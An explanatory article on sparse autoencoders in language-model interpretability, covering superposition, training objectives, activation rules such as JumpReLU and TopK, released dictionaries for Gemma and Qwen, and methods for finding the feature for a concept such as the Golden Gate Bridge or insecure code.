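# Interpretable features in large language models: extracting concepts with sparse autoencoders and testing whether they shape behaviour

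## Background: neurons, features and the idea of superposition

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, called features. When the larger network is a language model, many features respond to one recognisable concept, such as Abraham Lincoln, the Golden Gate Bridge or computer code with a security hole. Researchers use features to find out which concepts a model represents, then strengthen or weaken a feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The AI company Anthropic published the founding large-scale study in May 2024, using Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model since replaced by newer ones. The method was developed because of problems with an older approach, interpreting a network one neuron at a time.

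### One sentence inside a language model

A language model processes the sentence "We drove across the Golden Gate Bridge at dawn" as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers fixed during training. At this point the list for "Bridge" is the same whether the text is about a road or a card game.

The list then passes through the model's layers, of which a large model has dozens. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers at "Bridge" can come to reflect the "Golden" and "Gate" before it. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's list separately. Neither part replaces the list. Each adds its output to it, so if $x_0$ is the starting list and $a_j$ and $m_j$ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer $j$, the list after $\ell$ layers is

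$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (a_j + m_j).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this view of the transformer, the design behind the vast majority of current language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers pass information to later layers through the stream. For example, *Talking Heads* describes two language models in which some layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out.

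A model's activations at a layer are the numbers it computes there for one token. The model converts the last layer's activations for the current token into a probability for every possible next token. If the current token is "Gate", a good model gives "Bridge" a high probability.

### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is one number inside the MLP. The MLP expands the residual stream's list into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately (a common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero) and shrinks the result back to the original length. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that applying the function to each number separately makes training somewhat more likely to align concepts with individual neurons. This does not apply to the residual stream. An engineer could rotate its whole space, undo the rotation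 in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically with completely different numbers in the list. There is therefore no reason to expect a single number in the residual stream to match a concept, whereas a single neuron might.

Work on image models gave reason to think that individual neurons could be interpreted. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and found some that detect curves at a particular angle and others that detect dogs' heads from any side. But they also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite this neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each quite distinct, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a look that cats and cars share.

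A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Polysemanticity also makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider separately. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a 2017 article on visualising neurons as concluding that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets".

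The mixtures looked worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. When sparse autoencoders were being developed, neurons with a single clear meaning seemed to be the exception in language models, though some researchers argued in 2026 that most neurons are interpretable.

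### Two hypotheses about concepts

Concepts that are not represented by single neurons might still be represented by combinations of neurons. A list of $n$ numbers is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, and a fixed combination of the numbers is a direction in that space. Researchers had already found directions with a meaning in Word2vec, a small word-prediction network from 2013. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes the best-known example. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". The same step leads from "boy" to "girl" and from "uncle" to "aunt", so the space has something like a gender direction.

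The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. It holds that a network represents each concept as a direction, and the strength of the concept as the distance along it, so that the activations $x$ are roughly a weighted sum:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $f_i$ its strength on the current token. At "Bridge", the sum might contain a large amount of a Golden Gate direction, some of a direction for road travel, and nothing for Korean.

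In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, in which all are. One apparent counterexample to the strong version is that some language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which no single direction captures. However, the circle might result from several one-dimensional concepts being squeezed together. A sparse autoencoder relies on the weak version being true of the concepts it is meant to find.

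The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Olah and colleagues had introduced the term to describe a case in InceptionV1. One layer of that network has a neuron for cars, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same spot, so the network needs one fewer neuron.

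### Three concepts in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, but three concepts A, B and C can fit if their directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart. Every pair then has a cosine of −0.5. Projecting the activations onto A's direction gives a reading of how strongly A is present, and the same works for B and C. Each active concept also adds a false signal, called interference, to the readings for the other two, with the wrong sign and at half strength. A ReLU removes this interference as long as it is negative.

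| Concepts active, each at strength 1 | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is active, the readings recover it perfectly, even though three concepts share two dimensions. When two are active, the readings show the right concepts, but at half their true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activations are zero, exactly as if no concept were present. Shi and colleagues stress that no decoder can tell these last two situations apart, because their activations are identical.

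A space of $n$ dimensions holds at most $n$ directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, but when $n$ is large it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two randomly chosen directions is a sum of $n$ small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 0.7 in a plane and 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. Large cosines become so rare that the number of directions that can fit with every cosine below a fixed size grows exponentially with $n$. If the limit is 0.2, a simple probability argument guarantees room for about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and nearly 500 million in 2,000.

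Stored concepts can still be misread, because each active concept adds a small error to the reading of every other. In 1,000 dimensions with overlaps of around 0.03, ten concepts active at full strength typically produce a false reading of about 0.1, which a small threshold can filter out. A thousand active concepts produce a false reading of about 1, as large as a real one. The number of concepts active at once therefore matters much more than the number stored. Shi and colleagues report that, in general, when concepts are read by fixed projections, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of the number active together, but only with the logarithm of the number stored.

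Language seems to meet this condition. A sentence about driving over a bridge at dawn is unrelated to Korean, HTTP requests and nearly all the other concepts a model can represent. The condition is more likely to fail for concepts that come up constantly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent features may require cleaner directions than rare ones.

### What the toy models showed

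None of this proves that training produces superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested that on very small networks with artificial data, where they knew the concepts in advance. They trained a network to compress five concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, even though they interfered with one another. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

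Superposition would explain the cat-and-car neuron, because when directions outnumber neurons, most neurons must take part in several of them. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts are stored at right angles, each halfway between two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the concepts don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to build language models without superposition. Even when they let only one neuron fire at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic, because such neurons can give a lower loss (the penalty that training reduces). Suppose text offers four equally common situations, each followed by its own token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in situation A, the network predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for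 an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from superposition and how much from causes like these.

After failing to train a language model whose neurons each responded to a single concept, Bricken and colleagues decided to separate the concepts in an already trained model.

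### From the visual cortex to GPT-4

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large unknown set, finding that set is an older problem known as sparse dictionary learning. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied it as a theory of how the visual cortex encodes natural images, using more code elements than the image has dimensions. With so many elements, the same input can be described in many ways. In the plane above, A, B and C add up to zero, so one unit of A is the same point as two units of A plus one each of B and C. Requiring the description to use as few elements as possible selects the one with A alone.

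A sparse autoencoder approximately solves this problem, using a training objective that rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to the classical algorithms partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that the classical algorithms might be powerful enough to recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model can plausibly access the features that the autoencoder recovers. This similarity does not show whether the model actually does so.

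In autumn 2023, two groups showed that the approach worked on small transformers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it mainly to the residual streams of two openly available models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream is a list of 512 numbers in the first model and 1,024 in the second. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. A dictionary is the full set of features that one autoencoder has learned. It was not yet known whether any of these results would hold for a commercial model.

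Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, answered it for Claude 3 Sonnet. They took the two hypotheses as working assumptions and trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, the company's leading model when it was released in 2023.

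Numbers of this size do little to show whether the features are real parts of the model's workings, because an autoencoder returns a dictionary for any activations, including ones that do not fit the hypotheses. Each feature therefore needs examining. Bricken and colleagues require that people can describe when a feature is active, and that they can also describe how changing it affects the rest of the network, in a way that agrees with the first description. A feature that Cunningham and colleagues found in one of the Pythia models meets both requirements. It is active on some apostrophes, and removing it mainly makes the model less likely to write "s" next, as in "let's". It is harder to establish what the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to, among all the texts and pictures that a model might receive, and how it affects the model's output.

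## Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model

A sparse autoencoder learns only from a language model's activations. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the residual stream at one layer for every token, and shuffle the recorded activations. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each one from a few active features. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts it should find. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers could discover what it responds to only after training.

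### The training objective

Templeton and colleagues first multiplied all the activations by one constant, so that their average squared length equalled $D$, the number of entries in the residual stream. Let $x$ be the rescaled activations for one token. An autoencoder with $F$ features computes the strength of feature $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and rebuilds the activations as

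$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of $D$ weights, and $w_i \cdot x$ multiplies each weight by the matching entry of $x$ and adds up the results. The bias $b_i$ is a single number. If it is negative, the feature becomes active only when the weighted sum exceeds $|b_i|$. The vector $d_i$ gives the feature's direction, and $c$ is a constant list that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. The weights and biases form the encoder, and the vectors $d_i$ and the list $c$ form the decoder.

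Training minimises the average, over all tokens, of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|.$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ measures the reconstruction error. The sum is an L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. Because of the initial rescaling, the same $\lambda$ has roughly the same effect in models of different sizes.

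The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the decoder vector, prevents training from lowering the penalty by rescaling alone. Without it, training could halve every strength and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this would make the penalty negligible. Bricken and colleagues had prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replaced that constraint with the factor in the penalty, and its researchers believed this was the most important improvement to their recipe since the 2023 study. After training, they rescale each feature so that its decoder vector has length one, which doesn't change the reconstruction.

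Squared error gives a lot of weight to large activations, and a few are enormous, especially those for the first token of a text. Alibaba's Qwen team discarded such outliers when it built *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of dictionaries for its own language models. Gao and colleagues instead rescaled each token's list of activations to length one.

### A worked example

Suppose the activations are (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations equal 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), with a total strength of 2.8. They also equal 2 times (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 2. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalties are 1.12 and 0.8, so training favours the description with a single feature.

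The penalty also makes it worthwhile to reconstruct the activations imperfectly. If the single feature has strength $s$, the loss is

$$(2 - s)^2 + 0.4\,s,$$

which is lowest at $s = 1.8$. There the loss is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.8 for the perfect reconstruction. An encoder with weights (0.6, 0.8) and bias −0.2 produces exactly this strength. Researchers call the understatement shrinkage. A feature that doesn't overlap with any other active feature loses $\lambda/2$ of its strength, however strong it is, and a feature weaker than that disappears. Templeton and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$, so the loss would be 2.5 in this simple case. The activations themselves have a typical length of $\sqrt{D}$, or 64 for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Shrinkage therefore hardly matters for the strongest features on a token, but it can wipe out the faintest.

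A sparse description can be wrong. In the example, the single feature has the lower loss even if the model stores two separate concepts that happened to occur together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dictionary can end up with one feature for red triangles instead of separate features for red things and triangles.

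### Which layer, and how many features

Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the hidden layer of an MLP, so training takes less compute. In theory it also helps with concepts that several layers produce jointly, since the stream contains the sum of their outputs. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain abstract concepts. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features but not yet a narrow focus on predicting the next token.

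The compute needed for training is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, an autoencoder with more features gets fewer steps. To find the best balance, Templeton and colleagues trained many autoencoders with different combinations of the two and extrapolated the trends to larger amounts of compute. With the best combination for each amount, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best number of features grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps.

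Gao and colleagues also measured how much training an autoencoder needs before it stops improving. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. An autoencoder with ten times as many features would thus need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. Larger language models also needed autoencoders with more features to reach the same error.

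A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary, however. An infinitely large dictionary, as Gao and colleagues point out, could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token by having a feature for every possible list of activations, but we would learn nothing from it. Bussmann and colleagues report that real dictionaries often get worse at practical tasks as they grow, because general features split into narrower ones or stop firing in cases that a more specific feature covers.

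### Deciding which features are active

The L1 penalty should keep irrelevant features at zero without changing the strengths of relevant ones, but these goals conflict. Most newer designs handle them separately by changing the rule that turns the encoder's readings, $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, into strengths. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the same readings for four features on two tokens. Suppose that readings of 2 or more come from concepts that are present and that smaller readings are interference.

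| Rule | Strengths on token 1 | Strengths on token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ReLU with every bias lowered by 0.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with two features per token | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with two features per token on average | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

An ordinary ReLU can remove the interference only by also lowering the correct strengths. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders, which sets a feature's strength to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The threshold is learned separately for each feature. Gated autoencoders, an earlier design, use one calculation to determine whether a feature is active and another to estimate its strength. When the two share weights,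 they are mathematically equivalent to JumpReLU.

JumpReLU autoencoders replace the L1 penalty with $\lambda$ times the number of active features, so the penalty for an active feature is the same whether it is strong or weak. This makes training harder because a slight change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active features on a given token unchanged, which gives training no slope to follow. But the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because raising a threshold slightly pushes a small share of readings below it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average loss from the readings that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

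TopK, which Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest readings on each token and needs no penalty. Researchers can therefore set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. But a token that involves three concepts gets as many features as a token that involves one, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal". BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, because otherwise a feature's activity on one token would depend on which other tokens were in the batch.

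Gao and colleagues tested how much of the L1 design's disadvantage comes from shrinkage. They froze the selection of active features in trained autoencoders and recalculated the feature strengths to give the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in the L1 autoencoders, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down, but not in the TopK autoencoders. The correction closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so the L1 autoencoders must also have selected worse features.

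The newer rules' advantage over L1 is well established. Anthropic replicated it for both gated and TopK autoencoders in its Transformer Circuits Thread and found that the two performed similarly. A later recipe in the same series uses learned thresholds. It is less clear which of the newer rules is best. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated autoencoders at every level of sparsity, and at least as well as TopK. Randomly chosen features from all three were about equally interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that reconstruction alone is not enough to rank these rules. For example, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but comparisons with JumpReLU are mixed when researchers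 measure how well the language model predicts text using the reconstructed activations.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, change what the features have to achieve together. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_j}\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features only. The earliest features have to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, which favours general concepts. Later features can be more specific, and the general ones have to keep working without them. This reduces the gaps in general features at a small cost in reconstruction. It doesn't guarantee that another training run will produce the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

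### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues used the older L1 design for their three autoencoders, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each had fewer than 300 features active per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Variance explained is one minus the ratio of the autoencoder's average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the average activations. Because it uses squared distances, this measure makes the reconstruction seem closer than it is. If 35% of the variance is unexplained, the distance between the reconstruction and the activations is typically about 59% of the distance between the activations and their average.

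Many of the features were dead, meaning that they were inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had around 12 million live features, about four times as many as the middle one, although it had eight times as many features in total. This definition can't distinguish a useless feature from one for a concept too rare to appear in the sample.

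A dead feature stays dead because it contributes nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty. Small changes to its weights leave the loss the same, so training doesn't adjust them. A month before the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Anthropic had reported that fewer than 1% of features died under this recipe, which it had tried on a variety of transformers with dictionaries of up to several million features, but the problem evidently returned on Claude 3 Sonnet.

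Gao and colleagues found a remedy for dead features that worked at a similar scale. They start each feature with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and they add a small term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the working ones. The extra term increases training compute by about 10%. Up to 90% of features died without these measures, but only 7% died in the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, which used them. The Qwen team used the same extra term for *Qwen-Scope* and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its dictionaries.

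### What GPT-4 loses when the reconstruction replaces its activations

Researchers also test whether the autoencoder has captured the information that the language model uses, which variance explained doesn't measure. While the model is running, they replace its activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Using the 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

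On a more common measure, the same autoencoder scores 98.2%. This measure compares the reconstruction with the drastic alternative of setting the whole residual stream to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 2 normally and 12 when the stream is set to zero. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is small compared with the 10-point increase from zeroing the stream, but large language models need a great deal of extra training to reduce their loss by 0.18. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the comparison in terms of compute.

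Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but gives researchers more to interpret. Anthropic measured this trade-off on the residual stream of a four-layer model, using dictionaries of 131,072 features. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 reduced the number of active features per token from about 82 to about 9 and the loss recovered from 96% to 84%.

### Open dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

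Researchers who want to study features no longer have to train their own autoencoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. The Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026. A month later, another group, mostly at Alibaba, described autoencoders for the chat versions of Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and said it would release the weights.

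| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and some layers of the 8-billion version |
| Activations | Residual stream, MLP, attention | Residual stream | Residual stream, MLP, attention (8-billion version: residual stream only) |
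| Features per dictionary | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 32,000 to 128,000 | About 16,000 or 65,000 |
| Target number of active features | 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 | 80 or 160 |
| Rule | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | TopK | JumpReLU |

These dictionaries are smaller than the largest ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but there are many more of them. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter model have roughly 107 billion parameters, four times as many as the language model. Each feature needs 5,120 encoder weights and 5,120 decoder weights, and there is a dictionary of about 82,000 features for each of 64 layers at each of two levels of sparsity. He and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, using 14 GPUs and 5 to 9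 billion tokens of public text per model.

The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers have no agreed measure of a good sparse autoencoder. In its tests, using larger dictionaries and allowing more features to be active at once improved reconstruction but had little effect on how interpretable a language model judged the features to be. Frequently active features tend to be harder to interpret, and an additional penalty on them eliminated all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

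In the Gemma models, McDougall and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction damaged predictions more than replacing the output of an MLP or of attention. This is unsurprising, since the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have passed on, whereas replacing one MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream intact. In the Qwen3 models, however, He and colleagues found that replacing attention outputs did the most damage. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models differ and because the Gemma dictionaries reconstruct the output of attention before its final linear step, while the Qwen3 dictionaries reconstruct it afterwards.

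Reconstruction quality also varies with depth. In the smallest Qwen3 model, reconstructions of the residual stream and of the MLP outputs preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and then gradually better again. He and colleagues suggest that the early layers handle simple local patterns and the next few mix them, but they did not test this explanation.

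*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) reports results for small Matryoshka dictionaries of 4,096 features. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the reconstruction explained 54% of the variance with 20 active features and 70% with 160. On a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, it explained 72% and 88%. The percentage for one model is therefore a poor guide to the percentage for another, even with the same design and dictionary size.

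To find features connected to a model's behaviour, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends using residual-stream dictionaries with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. It also says that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders but hopes others will find the dictionaries useful.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

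Some of the unexplained variance comes from concepts that have no feature yet, and larger dictionaries can recover part of it. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results that predicts the unexplained share of the variance from the number of features, $n$, and the number active per token. With 32 active features it comes to approximately

$$0.20 + 1.49\, n^{-0.163}.$$

Increasing the dictionary from 131,072 features to 16.8 million would reduce the unexplained share from about 42% to 30%. With 32 active features, 20% would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became, and allowing 128 lowers this only to about 18%. This limit is an extrapolation, but Gao and colleagues found that a formula with a constant term for it fitted their results substantially better than one without.

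They offer two possible explanations for the constant. The activations may contain random noise, which no dictionary can compress into a few features. They may also contain structure that isn't a sum of a few directions, contrary to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. McDougall and colleagues call truly non-linear features "dark matter" and list the search for them as an open problem.

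The autoencoder itself adds errors. Shrinkage makes even the right features too weak, and a limit on the number of active features can exclude relevant ones on a complicated token. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish two further causes. The training text may contain too few examples of a concept, or the encoder may fail to find the best combination of features already in the dictionary. A better encoder would fix only the second problem. The encoder computes each reading with one weighted sum, whereas the classical methods search for a good combination separately for each input.

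Squared error measures the size of the remainder, but even a small missing part of the activations can have a large effect on the model's output. He and colleagues found that doubling the number of active features barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. To account for such effects, McDougall and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries further with a loss that also penalises changes in the model's predictions. But even a large drop in performance from leaving out the remainder doesn't prove that it contains undiscovered concepts, because an error in an arbitrary direction could also disrupt later layers.

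## Finding the feature for a concept, and telling when there is none

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has too many features to read through, so Templeton and colleagues searched it for the concepts that interested them. Their methods are simple and work well when a concept has its own feature. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model may represent the concept even if no single feature in the dictionary captures it.

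### The word "Bridge"

In the simplest search, researchers run the model on a single phrase about the concept, choose a token and list the features most active on it. They interpret these features using short labels written by a language model. The table shows the five strongest features for the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The last two columns are predictions from the labels, not measurements, for the final word of two other phrases.

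| Label, strongest feature first | "Golden Gate Park" | "Brooklyn Bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | Weak at most | Weak at most |
| The word "bridge" in several languages | Silent | Active |
| Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" | Active | Silent |
| The word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, in several languages | Silent | Active |
| Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square | Possibly active | Active |

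All five are reasonable responses to the phrase, but only the strongest is specific to this bridge. The right feature won't always come first, because the most active features on a prompt often relate to punctuation, syntax or particular words rather than the concept.

### Adding counterexamples

Using a set of prompts narrows the list. Templeton and colleagues kept only the features that were active on every prompt about a concept, and often discarded those that were also active on counterexamples. In the table, the counterexample "Golden Gate Park" should eliminate the feature for "Golden Gate" phrases, and "Brooklyn Bridge" should eliminate the two word features and the landmark feature. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds weakly to similar bridges and to other sights in San Francisco, so a filter that discards any feature that is even slightly active on a counterexample could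 lose the one we want.

For some topics, the researchers had Claude write the prompts, such as stories of AIs pretending to be good. Counterexamples were especially useful with pictures, because some features are active on many images regardless of what the images show. After the researchers excluded the features that were active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first for a picture of the bridge.

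### How a classifier found the insecure-code feature

It is hard to write one prompt that isolates insecure code. A vulnerable program also has a programming language, a purpose and a style, all of which have features. For this concept, Templeton and colleagues took a small collection of secure and vulnerable code examples and fitted a linear classifier to the feature strengths. The usual form of such a classifier is

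$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i f_i\Big),$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the code is vulnerable, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its learned weight, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A feature with a large positive weight is a candidate. This search led to feature 570,621 in the smallest dictionary, which is active on security vulnerabilities.

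With a small dataset and a million features, a feature can separate two groups of examples by chance. Suppose there are ten secure and ten vulnerable examples, and each feature is on or off at random, with equal probability, for each example. The probability that a given feature is on for every vulnerable example and off for every secure one is $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million, so we would expect about one such feature in a million. Real features don't activate at random like this, and most are inactive on any given text, but after finding a feature with a good classifier score, we still have to check what else activates it.

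A sparse probe reduces the problem by allowing the classifier only $k$ features. If $k = 1$ is enough, the concept probably has its own feature, and if accuracy keeps rising with $k$, the concept is spread over several. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) automates this kind of search for an image generator. Baker distinguishes labelling a given feature from finding the features for a concept, and argues that the second task has had less attention and takes more resources. ESSI first ranks features by how much larger their share of the total activity is in regions showing the concept than in regions showing other concepts. It then looks for the fewest top-ranked features with which a classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it has with every feature. The classifier's counterexamples come from the background of the same pictures, so they share the prompt and the style. Some of the alternative methods need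 between 2,000 and 9,000 times as much computation for the search. Text has no background that is as easy to cut out, so a language-model version would need people or another model to write the matched counterexamples.

### Neighbours and maps

Once researchers have one feature, they can find related ones by comparing decoder directions. The cosine similarity between two directions is usually higher if the concepts are related. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature are features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Further away come Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County, and further still, tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye and the vineyards of Médoc. The neighbourhood of an immunology feature has separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines and antibodies, with legal immunity well apart from all of them. This kind of search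 needs no prompts, and it can bring up concepts that nobody thought of testing. (Researchers can also rank features by attribution, a fast estimate of each feature's effect on the output, when they want to know what the model uses.)

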